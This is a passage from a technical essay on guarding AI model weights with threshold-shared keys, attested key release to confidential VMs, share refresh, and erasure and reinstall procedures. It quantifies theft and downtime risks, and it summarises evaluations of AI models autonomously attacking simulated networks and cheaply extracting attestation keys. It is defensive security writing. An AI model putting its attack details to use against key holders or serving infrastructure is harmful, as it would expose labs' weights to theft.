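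To unwrap the data key, each holder raises C to the power of its share and sends the result, called a partial decryption, to the server that needs the model. The server combines the partial decryptions as in RSA signing. In the running example, where g = 8 and Y = 201 modulo 607, if r was 12, then C is 330 and Yʳ is 76. Holders 3, 4 and 5 have the refreshed shares 98, 34 and 97, so they send 60, 454 and 552. Their multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, so the server computes 60¹⁰ · 454⁻¹⁵ · 552⁶ modulo 607 and gets 76, which is Yʳ. With numbers of realistic size, the server learns neither the private key nor any share, and the partial decryptions don't help it open other models.

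A holder can't tell from C which model C opens. A server with permission to load only a minor model could name that model in its request but send the C for the lab's most valuable model. Each holder should therefore keep its own signed list of models with the C for each, and take C from that list instead of from the request.

A key pair works well during training because the training machines can wrap a data key for each new checkpoint without contacting the holders. An intruder who arrives in June can't open the checkpoint from May unless it is still in memory or he gets three holders to help. However, a thief who copies the files also gets C. If a large quantum computer becomes available, or somebody solves the discrete logarithm problem another way, a thief who knows Y can compute s and open every copy he has kept. Using Pedersen's commitments during refreshes wouldn't prevent this, because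 s could still be computed from Y.

A lab that expects its weights to stay valuable for that long can share each model's data key directly. Three holders then send their shares to the server, using encryption that resists quantum computers, and the server assembles the key. This exposes nothing extra, since the server would receive that data key anyway. Assembling a wrapping key that covers many models this way would be a mistake, because the server could then decrypt all of them. Even with a thousand separately shared data keys, the holders would exchange only 640 kB of new shares per refresh. However, the machine that creates each data key has to deal the shares, so the holders must be online whenever the lab saves a checkpoint.

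### Deciding which server gets the key

The holders also need a way to tell an approved server from an intruder's. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for this, intended for labs that want to run proprietary models on a customer's premises. In this design, the weights arrive encrypted and become readable only inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the processor encrypts so that the people who run the physical computer can't read it. Confidential computing can also protect users' data from those people. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, treats protecting the data and the model as two aspects of the same problem.

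The lab builds the software image that the CVM starts from. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image contains the inference server, which runs the model, and a few supporting programs, with remote login switched off. As the machine starts, it records hashes of these components, called measurements. Changing the operating system's kernel, a driver or the inference server changes the measurements, and the machine can't get the production keys again until somebody approves the new measurements.

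NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for releasing a key. A verifier sends the CVM a fresh random challenge. The CVM returns a hardware attestation for the processor, the accelerators and the measured software, tied to the challenge so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The verifier compares this evidence with approved values and rejects problems such as unexpected firmware or disabled security features. A key broker then confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result, and sends the model's key over a secure channel. NVIDIA's version for Kubernetes, a system that distributes programs over many machines, also covers the program's image and runtime policy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires the design to "fail closed", which means that any mismatch prevents the key's release.

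In this design, a single key service can release the whole key, and in NVIDIA's version that service runs on the customer's premises. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design does not cover. Replacing the service with five holders would cover this threat, as long as no one person administers three of them.

To load a model, each holder would first send the server its own challenge. The server can put only 64 bytes of its own data in the processor's report, so it hashes all five challenges together with a new public key and includes the hash. Each holder recomputes the hash. If it matches, the report was made after that holder's challenge, and the public key belongs to that CVM. The holder then checks the evidence against its own policy, computes its partial decryption and encrypts it with the server's public key, so whoever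 carries the messages learns nothing. With three partial decryptions, the server recovers the data key, decrypts the weights into protected memory and erases the data key. The exchange takes less than a second even between distant sites, whereas reading 1 TB of weights at 2 GB a second takes more than eight minutes.

If all five holders rely on one verifier, an intruder who controls it can approve any server. Each holder therefore needs its own verifier and its own list of approved measurements. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires such lists to handle expiry and revocation. This matters because an attacker could start an old image with a known flaw, and its attestation would still be genuine. In a 3-of-5 group, at least three holders must remove the old image from their lists to block it.

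Servers crash and restart at any hour, so people can't approve each request as they would approve a release, but they can set a limit on how many to approve. If the lab plans to start 40 servers this week, the holders can leave the 41st request unanswered until someone explains it. NVIDIA's design already logs the key, the request and the policy version each time it releases or refuses a key, and the holders can compare these logs with the schedule.

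### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a format for stating where a model's weights may run once they leave the builder's servers. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and 91 public tests. The builder signs the conditions a machine must meet. A protected program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker and returns an attestation that ties together the challenge, a measurement of the program and an encryption key for the reply. The attestation comes from the processor and, where the conditions require it, the GPU. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this program can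 read it.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public tests only check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and do not verify the cryptographic evidence from the GPU. The quick-start demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. A lab that passes all 91 tests has confirmed that the code follows the protocol's rules, but it still has to test the hardware it plans to use.

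WCM's exchange, like NVIDIA's, goes through a key broker. The lab and its customer could split the broker's key between them. With three shares at the lab and two at the customer's site, the customer could not open the weights alone. The lab could refuse any restart, but an outage at the lab would also leave the customer unable to restart the model.

According to Help Net Security, a builder can withdraw access if the conditions change. A broker can enforce this only by refusing the next request, because a running server already has the weights. The approved software could erase the weights unless the holders renewed its permission, for example every 24 hours. But an attacker who had broken the software or the hardware could skip the erasure.

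### Forged attestations

All of these checks depend on a signature from a chip. An attacker who extracts the chip's attestation key can produce signatures as valid as the chip's own. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, says that one physical attack for extracting these keys, TEE.fail, costs $1,000 and takes 15 minutes. The attacker attaches a device to the server's memory modules, so only the data centre's physical security protects the keys.

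An attacker with such a key can run a program that copies the data key to a disk, and sign a report that identifies the program as the approved image. All five holders find the signature valid and answer. Raising the threshold to five wouldn't help, because the holders all trust the same chip, just as Bybit's signers all trusted the same web page.

The holders can also require checks that an attacker can't pass with an extracted chip key alone. Attestation reports identify the individual chip, so a lab can list the servers in its own buildings and reject a key extracted from a second-hand processor. Holders can also accept requests only from the site where the listed server stands, and only when that site's staff have scheduled a start. Requiring attestations from both the processor and the GPU may force the attacker to extract two keys. These checks are much weaker on a customer's premises,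 where the customer controls the building and can take a listed server apart.

Outside researchers can't fully check the GPU's part either, because only the component that runs in the operating system's kernel is open source. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) tested that component for weaknesses, but had to reconstruct the design from scattered, incomplete documents and infer how several other components work. It reported its security findings to NVIDIA.

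### What a refresh cannot undo

A refresh doesn't change the files or data keys that a thief already has. The lab's other remedy is to encrypt the weights again under a new data key:

| What a thief has | Effect of a refresh | Effect of re-encryption |
|---|---|---|
| One or two key shares | Makes them useless | None while the old key is in use |
| A copy of the encrypted weights | Stops him from collecting shares gradually | His copy still opens with the old key |
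| That copy and three shares from one period | None | None for that copy |
| A data key taken from a server | None | Protects files he has not yet copied |
| Readable weights | None | None |

Suppose a thief copies the encrypted file in January, and in November a flaw lets him break into three holders' systems on the same evening. He can then decrypt the January copy, no matter how many times the holders have refreshed their shares in between.

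Re-encrypting the model in June would have prevented this only if the holders had also destroyed the old data key. Once three of the five have erased their shares of that key, the other two can't recover it. January's file is then permanently unreadable, provided no server or backup has kept a copy of the key. A lab could easily re-encrypt every few months, since 1 TB takes about eight minutes at 2 GB a second, but making sure that every copy of the old key is gone is harder.

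A lab that uses one wrapping key for many models has to replace that key too, since it also opens January's copy. The lab must rewrap the data keys of all its other models before it erases the old wrapping key. If each model has its own shared data key, the holders can erase one key without affecting the other models.

Changing only the wrapping key leaves the data key the same, which can give a thief who already has the encrypted weights and their wrapped data key a second way to decrypt them. He can get the old wrapping key, or he can get the new one along with the newly wrapped data key. The change helps only after the holders have erased the old wrapping key, and even then the thief can still go after the new one.

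A lab can limit the damage from a released data key by encrypting each weight file under its own data key. If eight servers each run an eighth of the model, each server needs only the keys for its own files, so an intruder on one server gets an eighth of the model.

### Running a model without decrypting it

In principle, the holders could run the model on shares of the weights, so that no machine ever held the complete weights. Each layer multiplies its weights by the previous layer's outputs. These outputs have to be secret too, because anyone who saw enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could solve for its weights.

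The holders therefore have to multiply shares by shares. In a 3-of-5 scheme this takes all five holders, who must then exchange messages to turn the results back into shares of a parabola. They can add up the products first and exchange one value per output instead of one per weight. Other steps, such as comparing two numbers or computing an exponential, take many more exchanges. Byte-sized shares are enough for storage, but computation needs shares of around 64 bits to hold sums of thousands of products, so each holder would need about 8 TB of fast memory for a 1 TB model.

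In *PUMA* (2023), Dong, Lu and colleagues divided the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model among three servers, any two of which could together have recovered the weights. Generating one token (a word or part of one) took about five minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 12 hours per token, or about seven minutes on a system a hundred times faster.

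GPUs speed up the work considerably. *SIGMA* (Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues, 2024) reports running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 44 seconds. But the system was designed for two parties, one with a model and the other with a private question, so the model's owner still holds the weights in readable form, and an intruder could steal them.

Faster chips also can't remove the delay between sites. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each needs 50 rounds of messages, so that one token takes 5,000 rounds. At 0.1 milliseconds per round inside one building, that takes half a second. At 150 milliseconds per round between sites, it takes 12.5 minutes. The holders would have to be in the same building to run a model at a useful speed, and one intruder could more easily reach all of them there. For a large model, a lab has little choice but to decrypt the weights on the servers that run it.

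### Thefts that remain

Those servers are then the easiest place to steal the weights. NVIDIA's threat model excludes flaws in the inference server, and an attacker who exploits such a flaw can run their own code inside the CVM. The holders cannot detect this, because the server is running the approved image.

The size of the weights offers some protection against theft. Suppose a site generates 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, or 35 GB of text a day. If the lab caps outgoing traffic at twice that, a thief who uses all the spare capacity needs 29 days to send out 1 TB. Compressing each weight to 4 bits could halve the time, but the lab would still have two weeks to notice the unusual traffic. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced limits of this kind on the systems where it keeps weights.

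A cap cannot protect keys, because a 32-byte key fits in a single short answer. A thief who already has the encrypted file needs only the data key from a server. The cap must therefore also cover the places that store encrypted copies. Legitimate backups and transfers to new sites are very large, but they are rare enough for staff to approve one at a time.

RAND's table of security controls for model weights has no entry for outgoing bandwidth, but it covers other routes to the same files. It recommends access by role, separate network segments for systems that process weights, guarded rooms, and secure servers instead of local devices. These controls are especially important for research, because people who inspect and modify a model can't do all their work in an image with no login and often need readable weights outside the protections for the serving fleet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model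 Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives an idea of how much security work remains after a lab adopts a shared key. It proposes 262 controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, to address 31 highly feasible kinds of attack. RAND expects labs to be able to introduce them over six to 12 months.

An attacker can also learn from a model without taking its files, through distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. The Internet-Draft *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) proposes adding stricter release rules for information beyond ordinary answers, such as a model's raw scores for possible next tokens, to confidential computing, usage quotas and anomaly detection. An attacker who stays within the quota and uses only ordinary answers can still train an imitation, though it will usually be weaker than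 the original.

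## Choosing the threshold and the refresh interval

Most of the examples have used a 3-of-5 group, but the protocols work with many other group sizes and thresholds. A thief needs t holders to steal the key. An accident or a saboteur can stop the lab from using it by disabling n − t + 1 holders, which leaves fewer than t. A higher threshold therefore makes theft harder and stoppages more likely. Adding holders at the same threshold has the reverse effect, since a thief has more machines to try.

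The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) faced this trade-off in its 2025 election. It used Helios, a voting system that encrypts ballots, and gave each of three trustees one part of the decryption key. The IACR's statement, copied to a mailing list as *When your security is too secure*, explains that Helios needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee permanently lost his part, so nobody could read the result. heise online's *WTF* identifies him as Moti Yung, who co-wrote the 1991 paper on mobile adversaries. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 scheme. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing his part before the count, a 3-of-3 scheme fails 5.9% of the time and a 2-of-3 scheme fails 0.12% of the time, but the 2-of-3 scheme lets any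 two trustees read the votes.

### Theft and downtime in numbers

Suppose an intruder has a probability p of breaking into any given holder during one period, and a break-in at one holder makes a break-in at another no more likely. The chance that he gets at least t shares from that period is

P(theft) = the sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k = t, t + 1, …, n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. The formula for downtime has the same shape. If each holder is out of service for a fraction d of the time, independently of the others, the key is unavailable for a fraction

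P(unavailable) = the sum of C(n, k) · dᵏ · (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k = n − t + 1, …, n.

Suppose five holders each have a 2% chance of a break-in every week, and the staff remove each intruder before the week ends. The 2% figure is invented, and a lab would have to substitute its own. With t = 3 and a weekly refresh, the chance of theft in one week is 10·0.02³·0.98² + 5·0.02⁴·0.98 + 0.02⁵, or about 0.0078%. Over 52 weeks this adds up to about 0.4%.

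If the shares never change, the whole year is one period. Each holder then has a 1 − 0.98⁵² = 65% chance of at least one break-in, and putting 65% into the same formula gives a 77% chance that the thief ends the year with three shares. Refreshing the shares cuts this risk by a factor of almost 200, even though each machine is just as easy to break into.

We assume that each holder is down 1% of the time. The table shows results for thresholds from two to five. Its fourth column also includes a 0.1% chance each week that a single flaw compromises all five holders.

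| Scheme | Theft in a year, fixed shares | Theft in a year, weekly refresh | Weekly refresh, with the shared flaw | Key unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 95% | 18% | 22% | 0.000005% |
| 3-of-5 | 77% | 0.4% | 5.5% | 0.001% |
| 4-of-5 | 43% | 0.004% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 12% | 0.00002% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

A 3-of-5 group is unavailable for about five minutes a year and a 5-of-5 group for about 18 days. The last two rows also break the condition n ≥ 2t − 1, so corrupt holders could block a refresh or destroy the key.

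### One flaw that opens every holder

The fourth column matters most. Five holders that run the same operating system, answer to the same administrators or install the same updates don't fail independently. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that makes several supposedly separate parts fail. A 0.1% weekly chance of such a failure adds up to 1 − 0.999⁵² = 5.1% over a year, more than twelve times the risk from separate break-ins in the 3-of-5 group. It gives the thief all five shares from the same period, so neither refreshing nor a higher threshold reduces this figure.

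Nobody seems to have measured this rate for key holders. A weekly chance of 0.1% means one such event about every 19 years on average, which looks optimistic for machines that install packages from public repositories. Poisoned packages reached OpenAI's systems twice in the spring of 2026.

Installing patches quickly helps less than it used to. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, estimates that attackers now begin exploiting a vulnerability an average of seven days before its patch comes out (Kutscher, 2026). It also describes ransomware groups that attack hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual machines on one computer. By encrypting a hypervisor's storage, they can disable all its virtual machines at once. If five holders ran on one hypervisor, this attack would stop them all, and an intruder who controlled the hypervisor might also be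 able to read all five shares.

Suppose the lab uses three different sets of software, with two holders on the first, two on the second and one on the third. Each set has its own 0.1% weekly chance of a flaw that opens every machine running it. This makes three flaws possible instead of one, but each opens at most two holders, so the thief still has to break into at least one more machine in the same week. The yearly risk for the 3-of-5 group falls from 5.5% to about 1%. Keeping identical machines and raising the threshold to five would have lowered the risk only to 5.1% and caused 18 days of downtime. When the holders run different software, a higher threshold becomes useful again, and a 4-of-5 group on the three sets has a yearly risk of about 0.02%.

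Sharing an administrator or a site can cause the same problem. If one administrator can log in to all five holders, a 0.1% weekly chance that somebody bribes, threatens or tricks that person adds the same 5% a year. If all five holders are at one site and power cuts take them down 0.1% of the time, the key is unavailable for nearly nine hours a year instead of five minutes. A lab with money for either two more holders or a second, separately run site should usually choose the site.

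Holders who run different software can still share a flaw, because they must all follow the same signing protocol. A mistake in that protocol, of the kind that let one corrupt holder extract a wallet's key, would affect every implementation.

### How long intruders stay

In the example, refreshing the 3-of-5 group every two weeks instead of every week raises the yearly risk from separate break-ins from 0.4% to 1.5%. The risk is 5.3% with a four-week interval and 30% with a three-month interval. Doubling the interval roughly doubles each holder's chance of a break-in per period, which multiplies the chance of three break-ins by about eight. There are half as many periods in a year, so the yearly risk grows about fourfold. For a threshold of t, it grows by a factor of about 2ᵗ⁻¹.

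By this measure, separate break-ins are about as dangerous as the shared flaw if shares are refreshed every four weeks, and less than a tenth as dangerous if they are refreshed weekly. Refreshing daily could lower the risk by at most another 0.4 percentage points, so the lab would do better to work on the shared flaw.

All of this assumes that intruders are gone within a week, but they often stay longer. According to Kutscher, the median time an intruder spent in a network before detection was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall rise largely to intruders who hide on edge devices, such as routers and VPN gateways, that ordinary security software doesn't monitor. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a piece of malware used on such devices, stayed for nearly 400 days. The true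 figures may be higher because these exclude undetected intrusions.

If shares are refreshed weekly, a spy who spends 122 days in a lab's network has 17 or 18 periods in which to steal them, but he must get three shares within one period. If they are refreshed yearly, his whole stay would probably fall within one period, and the refresh would not hinder him. The possibility of a 122-day stay is therefore a reason to choose an interval of days or weeks.

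A short interval isn't enough if the intruder keeps access to the holders, because he then gets their new shares at each refresh. Suppose each clean holder still has a 2% weekly chance of a break-in, but the intruder stays for 122 days. A holder is then clean for 50 weeks on average and compromised for the next 17, or about 26% of the time. On any given day there is an 11% chance that at least three of the five are compromised, even if the holders refresh every minute. If each stay lasts two weeks, the chance is about 0.05%.

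The lab must therefore shorten intruders' stays as well as the time between refreshes. Ostrovsky and Yung's machines restarted from read-only memory. A modern holder can similarly reinstall all its software from a trusted image shortly before each refresh, even if no one suspects a break-in. The reinstall should come before the refresh because an intruder who is present during a refresh counts in both periods. If every break-in in the original example overlapped a refresh, the yearly risk would rise from 0.4% to as much as 3%.

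A restart may not remove the intruder. BRICKSTORM runs in the memory of network appliances and, according to Kutscher, routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. He also warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A lab should keep the holders' logs for at least two years, because it needs logs going back to the break-in to find out whether the intruder controlled three holders in one period.

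### How fast attackers move

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI systems attack simulated corporate networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

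AISI's results on these networks don't include how long the models took. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds on one reverse-engineering task (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI had estimated that a human expert would need about 12 hours, so the model was about 70 times faster. The ratio for a whole network attack could be very different, because the attacker has to wait for scans, logins and file transfers. Even at human speed, a 20-hour attack fits easily within a weekly refresh period and just within a daily one.

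These networks were easy targets. They had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model started with access to the network, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic tests probably need defenders who can detect and counter an attack. There is some evidence from outside such simulations, though. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* mentions a swarm of AI agents that kept up an intrusion for several days and crossed several trust boundaries, the points where one system should stop trusting another.

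Attacks are also cheap to repeat. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt at its simulations at about $85 for two Claude Opus models, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's monitoring, and they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker with such models can work on all five holders at once, whereas the mobile adversary in the original theory was dangerous mainly because he could take his time.

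Refreshing shares more often gives little protection when the five holders share a network. If an attacker can cross that network in an afternoon, he can get three shares from the same period under a weekly schedule, and probably under a daily one. An hourly refresh might stop him, but only if the lab also reinstalled every machine each hour. The lab is better protected if control of two holders gives an attacker no route to a third.

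People also have little time to react to a break-in. In 2022, intruders who broke into a network typically took more than eight hours to hand their access to a second criminal group. In 2025, Kutscher reports, the median was 22 seconds. A holder should therefore lock its share automatically when it detects signs of a break-in. The staff can then reinstall that machine and refresh every holder's share without waiting for the next scheduled refresh. The public key stays the same, so a false alarm creates only an hour or two of work for them.

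### What an attack costs

The formulas treat break-ins as chance events, but a thief who plans an attack weighs its cost against what he can gain. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource. Either can seize it at any time, at a cost, and the other does not see this immediately. Each wants to control the resource for as long as possible at the lowest cost. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders to the game and uses a version in which both sides move at regular intervals.

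If the defender resets the resource every L weeks and the attacker seizes it at a random moment, the attacker keeps it for L/2 weeks on average. If control is worth V a week and an attack costs C, he makes a profit on average only if V·L/2 is greater than C, so the defender can deter him by setting L below 2C/V. For an attack that costs $200,000 and control worth $50,000 a week, resets must come less than eight weeks apart. If AI makes the same attack ten times cheaper, they must come less than 5.6 days apart. *FlipThem* describes this effect in a game with several resources, where the attacker gives up once the defender's reset rate passes a certain level.

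This reasoning applies to a holder that keeps its share in an HSM, because an intruder who can't copy the share can misuse it only until staff remove his access. If he can copy the shares of a wrapping key, the reasoning fails, because once he has three he can still use them after a later reset.

In *Threshold FlipThem*, Leslie, Sherfield and Smart (2015) studied an attacker who needs to control a threshold number of resources, and looked for settings under which a rational attacker wouldn't try. They found that when the defender resets everything at once, as in a refresh, the best strategies depend on the threshold and the costs but not on the number of resources. Under the binomial formula, by contrast, going from 3-of-5 to 3-of-7 raises the yearly risk from 0.4% to 1.4%. Each added machine makes accidental break-ins more common, but an attacker who chooses his targets has to break into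 three machines either way.

*Multi-Rate Threshold FlipThem* (Leslie, Sherfield and Smart, 2017) lets the cost differ between resources. Suppose that breaking into a lab's five holders within one period would cost $50,000, $60,000, $100,000, $300,000 and $300,000. With a threshold of three, a thief can break into the cheapest three for $210,000, so spending more to protect the two strongest holders would not make the theft more expensive. Raising the threshold to four increases the thief's cost to $510,000, but it also makes sabotage cheaper. If disabling a holder costs as much as breaking into it, stopping a 3-of-5 group costs $210,000, while stopping a 4-of-5 group costs only $110,000. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* offers a way to calculate the costs of both collusion and interruption when choosing a threshold.

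### Weighted shares and departments

In Shamir's example, the company president has three shares and can act alone. Giving one holder extra shares can reflect seniority, but it also makes that holder a better target. Suppose holder A has two of the five shares and three other holders have one each. A thief who breaks into A's machine then needs only one more. If every machine still has a 2% weekly chance of being broken into, the yearly risk of theft rises from 0.4% to about 6%, and downtime rises from 0.001% to 0.03%. A's weekly chance of a break-in would have to be about one-seventeenth of the others' to bring the risk of theft back to 0.4%.

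A lab may want to require holders from different departments, so that no single manager or team can use the key alone. The easiest way is to limit how many holders each department runs. In a 3-of-5 group with two holders in security, two in engineering and one in legal, any three holders come from at least two departments, and no department can block the group by itself. This needs no special cryptography, but the lab has to keep to the limit when it replaces a machine or reorganises its teams.

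A stricter rule might require two of three holders from security and two of three from engineering. An ordinary 4-of-6 scheme doesn't enforce this, since all three security holders and one engineer could use the key. The lab can instead divide the key into two parts that add up to it, and split each part 2-of-3 among the holders in one department. In the running example, modulo 101, security's part might be 30 and engineering's 12, which add up to the key, 42. All three security holders together could learn only the 30, which reveals nothing about the key.

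A refresh of such a scheme must move a random amount from one department's part to the other's, as well as renewing the shares within each department. If each department refreshed only its own shares, the parts would stay at 30 and 12, and a thief could recover the 30 from two security holders in January and the 12 from two engineering holders in June. Adding 55 to security's part and subtracting it from engineering's gives 85 and 58, whose sum is still 42 modulo 101. Every holder picks a random amount and gives shares of it to one department and shares of its negative to the other, so that nobody knows the total moved.

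With the rates used above, this arrangement has a yearly theft risk of about 0.007% with weekly refreshes, compared with 0.012% for 4-of-6. But it is unavailable 0.06% of the time instead of 0.002%, because two failures in the same department stop it. Ordinary threshold software supports only a single threshold, so the lab would also have to write and audit its own extension. For most labs, the limit on holders per department is probably enough.

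A lab could also program its holders to require signed approval from two departments before using their shares. This rule restrains employees and hijacked pipelines, but a thief who has copied the shares can ignore it.

### Settings for three keys

An offline root key, a daily release key and a wrapping key call for different choices. The following settings are a reasonable starting point for a lab that can keep its holders separate:

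| Key | Threshold | Scheduled refresh | Refresh immediately when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline root key | 3-of-5 | At every signing ceremony, at least once a year | A seal is broken or a keeper leaves |
| Daily release key | 3-of-5 | Weekly | A holder shows signs of a break-in |
| Wrapping key | 4-of-7 | Weekly | A holder shows signs of a break-in |

The root key signs other keys a few times a year, and its holders can spend the rest of the time switched off in separate safes, where intruders on the network can't reach them. A weekly refresh would mostly expose the machines by switching them on. The greater danger is that shares disappear unnoticed, as at the IACR. If each safe has a 1% yearly chance of losing its share, and nobody looks for five years, there is a 0.11% chance that at least three are gone. Checking all five every year and restoring any missing share reduces this to 0.005%.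 The same figures apply to a thief who opens the safes one at a time. The lab should bring all five holders to the ceremony, including those it doesn't need for signing. Kondi and colleagues' limit would allow one to stay in its safe during a refresh, but then nobody would have checked it. If a keeper leaves the company, the lab should reshare the key to a new machine.

For the release key, staff availability matters more than machine availability. If every holder needs somebody to look into failed checks, and each team is unreachable 5% of the time, a 3-of-5 group is unable to sign 0.12% of the time. For a 4-of-5 group, this rises to 2.3%, or about eight days a year, and staff would soon look for ways around the 4-of-5 rule. A lower threshold is tolerable because the lab can revoke a stolen signing key. The refresh should run at a quiet hour because the holders have to delete any nonces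 they have prepared.

A stolen wrapping key can't be made harmless if the thief has copies of the encrypted files, and if the key is lost, the files can't be decrypted. The lab therefore needs a higher threshold and more spare holders. With the rates in the example, a 4-of-7 group has a yearly theft risk of 0.03% from separate break-ins, less than a tenth of the 3-of-5 figure. The group can still open a model if any three shares are lost or any three machines fail. If no department runs more than three of the seven holders, no department can use or block the key alone.

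All seven holders have to confirm their new shares before they erase the old ones. If each holder's machine is down 1% of the time, at least one will be unavailable at about 7% of refreshes. That means three or four delays a year with weekly refreshes, or about 25 with daily ones. During each delay, old and new shares exist side by side until somebody repairs the machine. Weekly refreshes already make separate break-ins a small part of the total risk, so daily refreshes are not worth the extra delays. A lab that has to refresh over an unreliable network would need ten holders for a threshold of four, or could keep seven and lower the threshold to three.

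## What the schemes require of a lab's infrastructure

The risk figures behind those settings are valid only if holders erase their old shares, a reinstall removes an intruder, and nobody controls several holders at once. The lab has to build systems that ensure all three. If one of these systems fails, the holders still sign and unwrap keys as usual, so the staff won't notice unless they test for it. It is safest to test on a rehearsal group of holders whose shared key protects nothing.

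### Erasing old shares

Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg (2000), in *Maintaining Authenticated Communication in the Presence of Break-Ins*, warn that one holder's failure to erase old data can compromise every holder. In a 3-of-5 group, a thief who finds one unerased share needs only two more from the same period. They add that releasing the memory isn't enough, because the data stays there until it is overwritten. On magnetic disks, even overwriting may fail if the data was there for more than a few seconds.

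Old data is harder to erase from flash drives. To spread wear evenly, a flash drive writes the new version of a file to different cells and leaves the old version where the holder's software can't reach it until the drive reuses the space.

A more reliable method is to encrypt the stored share under a storage key that exists only inside an HSM. At each refresh, the HSM creates a new storage key and the holder encrypts its new share with it. Once the holder has everyone's confirmations, the HSM destroys the old storage key, which makes any remaining copy of the old encrypted share unreadable.

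The lab must check what happens when its HSM deletes a key. Some HSMs automatically copy keys to other modules. Entrust's nShield modules store keys as encrypted files on the host computer, so deleting a file leaves any backup of it usable. Amazon's Key Management Service waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a deleted key, and an administrator can cancel the deletion during that time. If the lab refreshes shares weekly, an old share encrypted under such a key would stay recoverable for at least one more refresh period.

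Disk snapshots can undo most of the benefit of refreshing. Suppose a lab refreshes a 3-of-5 group every week but keeps each holder's daily snapshots, unencrypted, for 30 days. An intruder who breaks into a holder and its snapshots finds the current share and at least four older ones. The intruder can then combine shares from break-ins up to four weeks apart. With the 2% weekly chance of a break-in used earlier, the yearly risk from separate break-ins rises from 0.4% to more than 10%.

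Encrypting the stored share solves this for disk snapshots, but a snapshot of a running virtual machine also copies its memory, which contains the share whenever the holder is using it. Crash dumps, swap files and debugging logs can also capture the share. A holder should run on a physical machine with crash dumps and swapping switched off, and its logs should record only period numbers, commitments and results. Canetti and colleagues consider offline backup tapes acceptable if the only threat is a remote break-in, but a lab that also worries about its own employees can't make that exception.

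To test erasure, the staff can record the rehearsal group's shares, run a refresh, and search every disk, snapshot, backup, log and memory dump for the old values. They should search for the shares in each format that software might have used, such as hexadecimal. Then somebody from another team, with access to all the backup systems, should try to rebuild last month's test key. Neither test can detect old shares in a flash drive's hidden cells, so the lab still needs the erasable storage key.

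### Returning a breached holder to a clean state

Like Ostrovsky and Yung, Canetti and colleagues keep each machine's program in read-only memory, because a machine can't recover if an intruder can change its program. They suggest a CD-ROM that the machine reads at every refresh, or an operating system that blocks changes to certain memory after start-up. RAND (2024) grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, the level meant to stop cybercrime groups and insiders, it includes a related measure in which the lab keeps a read-only "gold image" of all software that protects the weights and frequently compares the running copies with it.

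After a break-in, the staff disconnect the holder and install the image on a wiped machine. The group then restores the holder's share and refreshes all the shares, as described earlier. Restoring the share from a backup would be a mistake, because the backup may be out of date or the intruder may have altered it.

Reinstalling a machine from an image has two weak points. If malware gets into the system that builds the image, every reinstall puts it back, so two teams should independently build the image from the same source code and compare hashes. A reinstall also leaves the firmware in the motherboard, network card and remote-management controller unchanged, so after a confirmed break-in the lab should replace the whole machine, and it should keep a spare ready.

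The security team can test the procedure by planting harmless marker programs in the operating system, boot loader and firmware, then asking staff to clean the machine without telling them where the markers are. Any marker left after the cleaning shows where an intruder's code could also remain.

### Restoring authenticated channels

When a thief announces a false communication key, the 1995 protocol exposes the thief only if the genuine announcement also arrives. Canetti and colleagues study an attacker who can read, change, delete and insert messages on the network.

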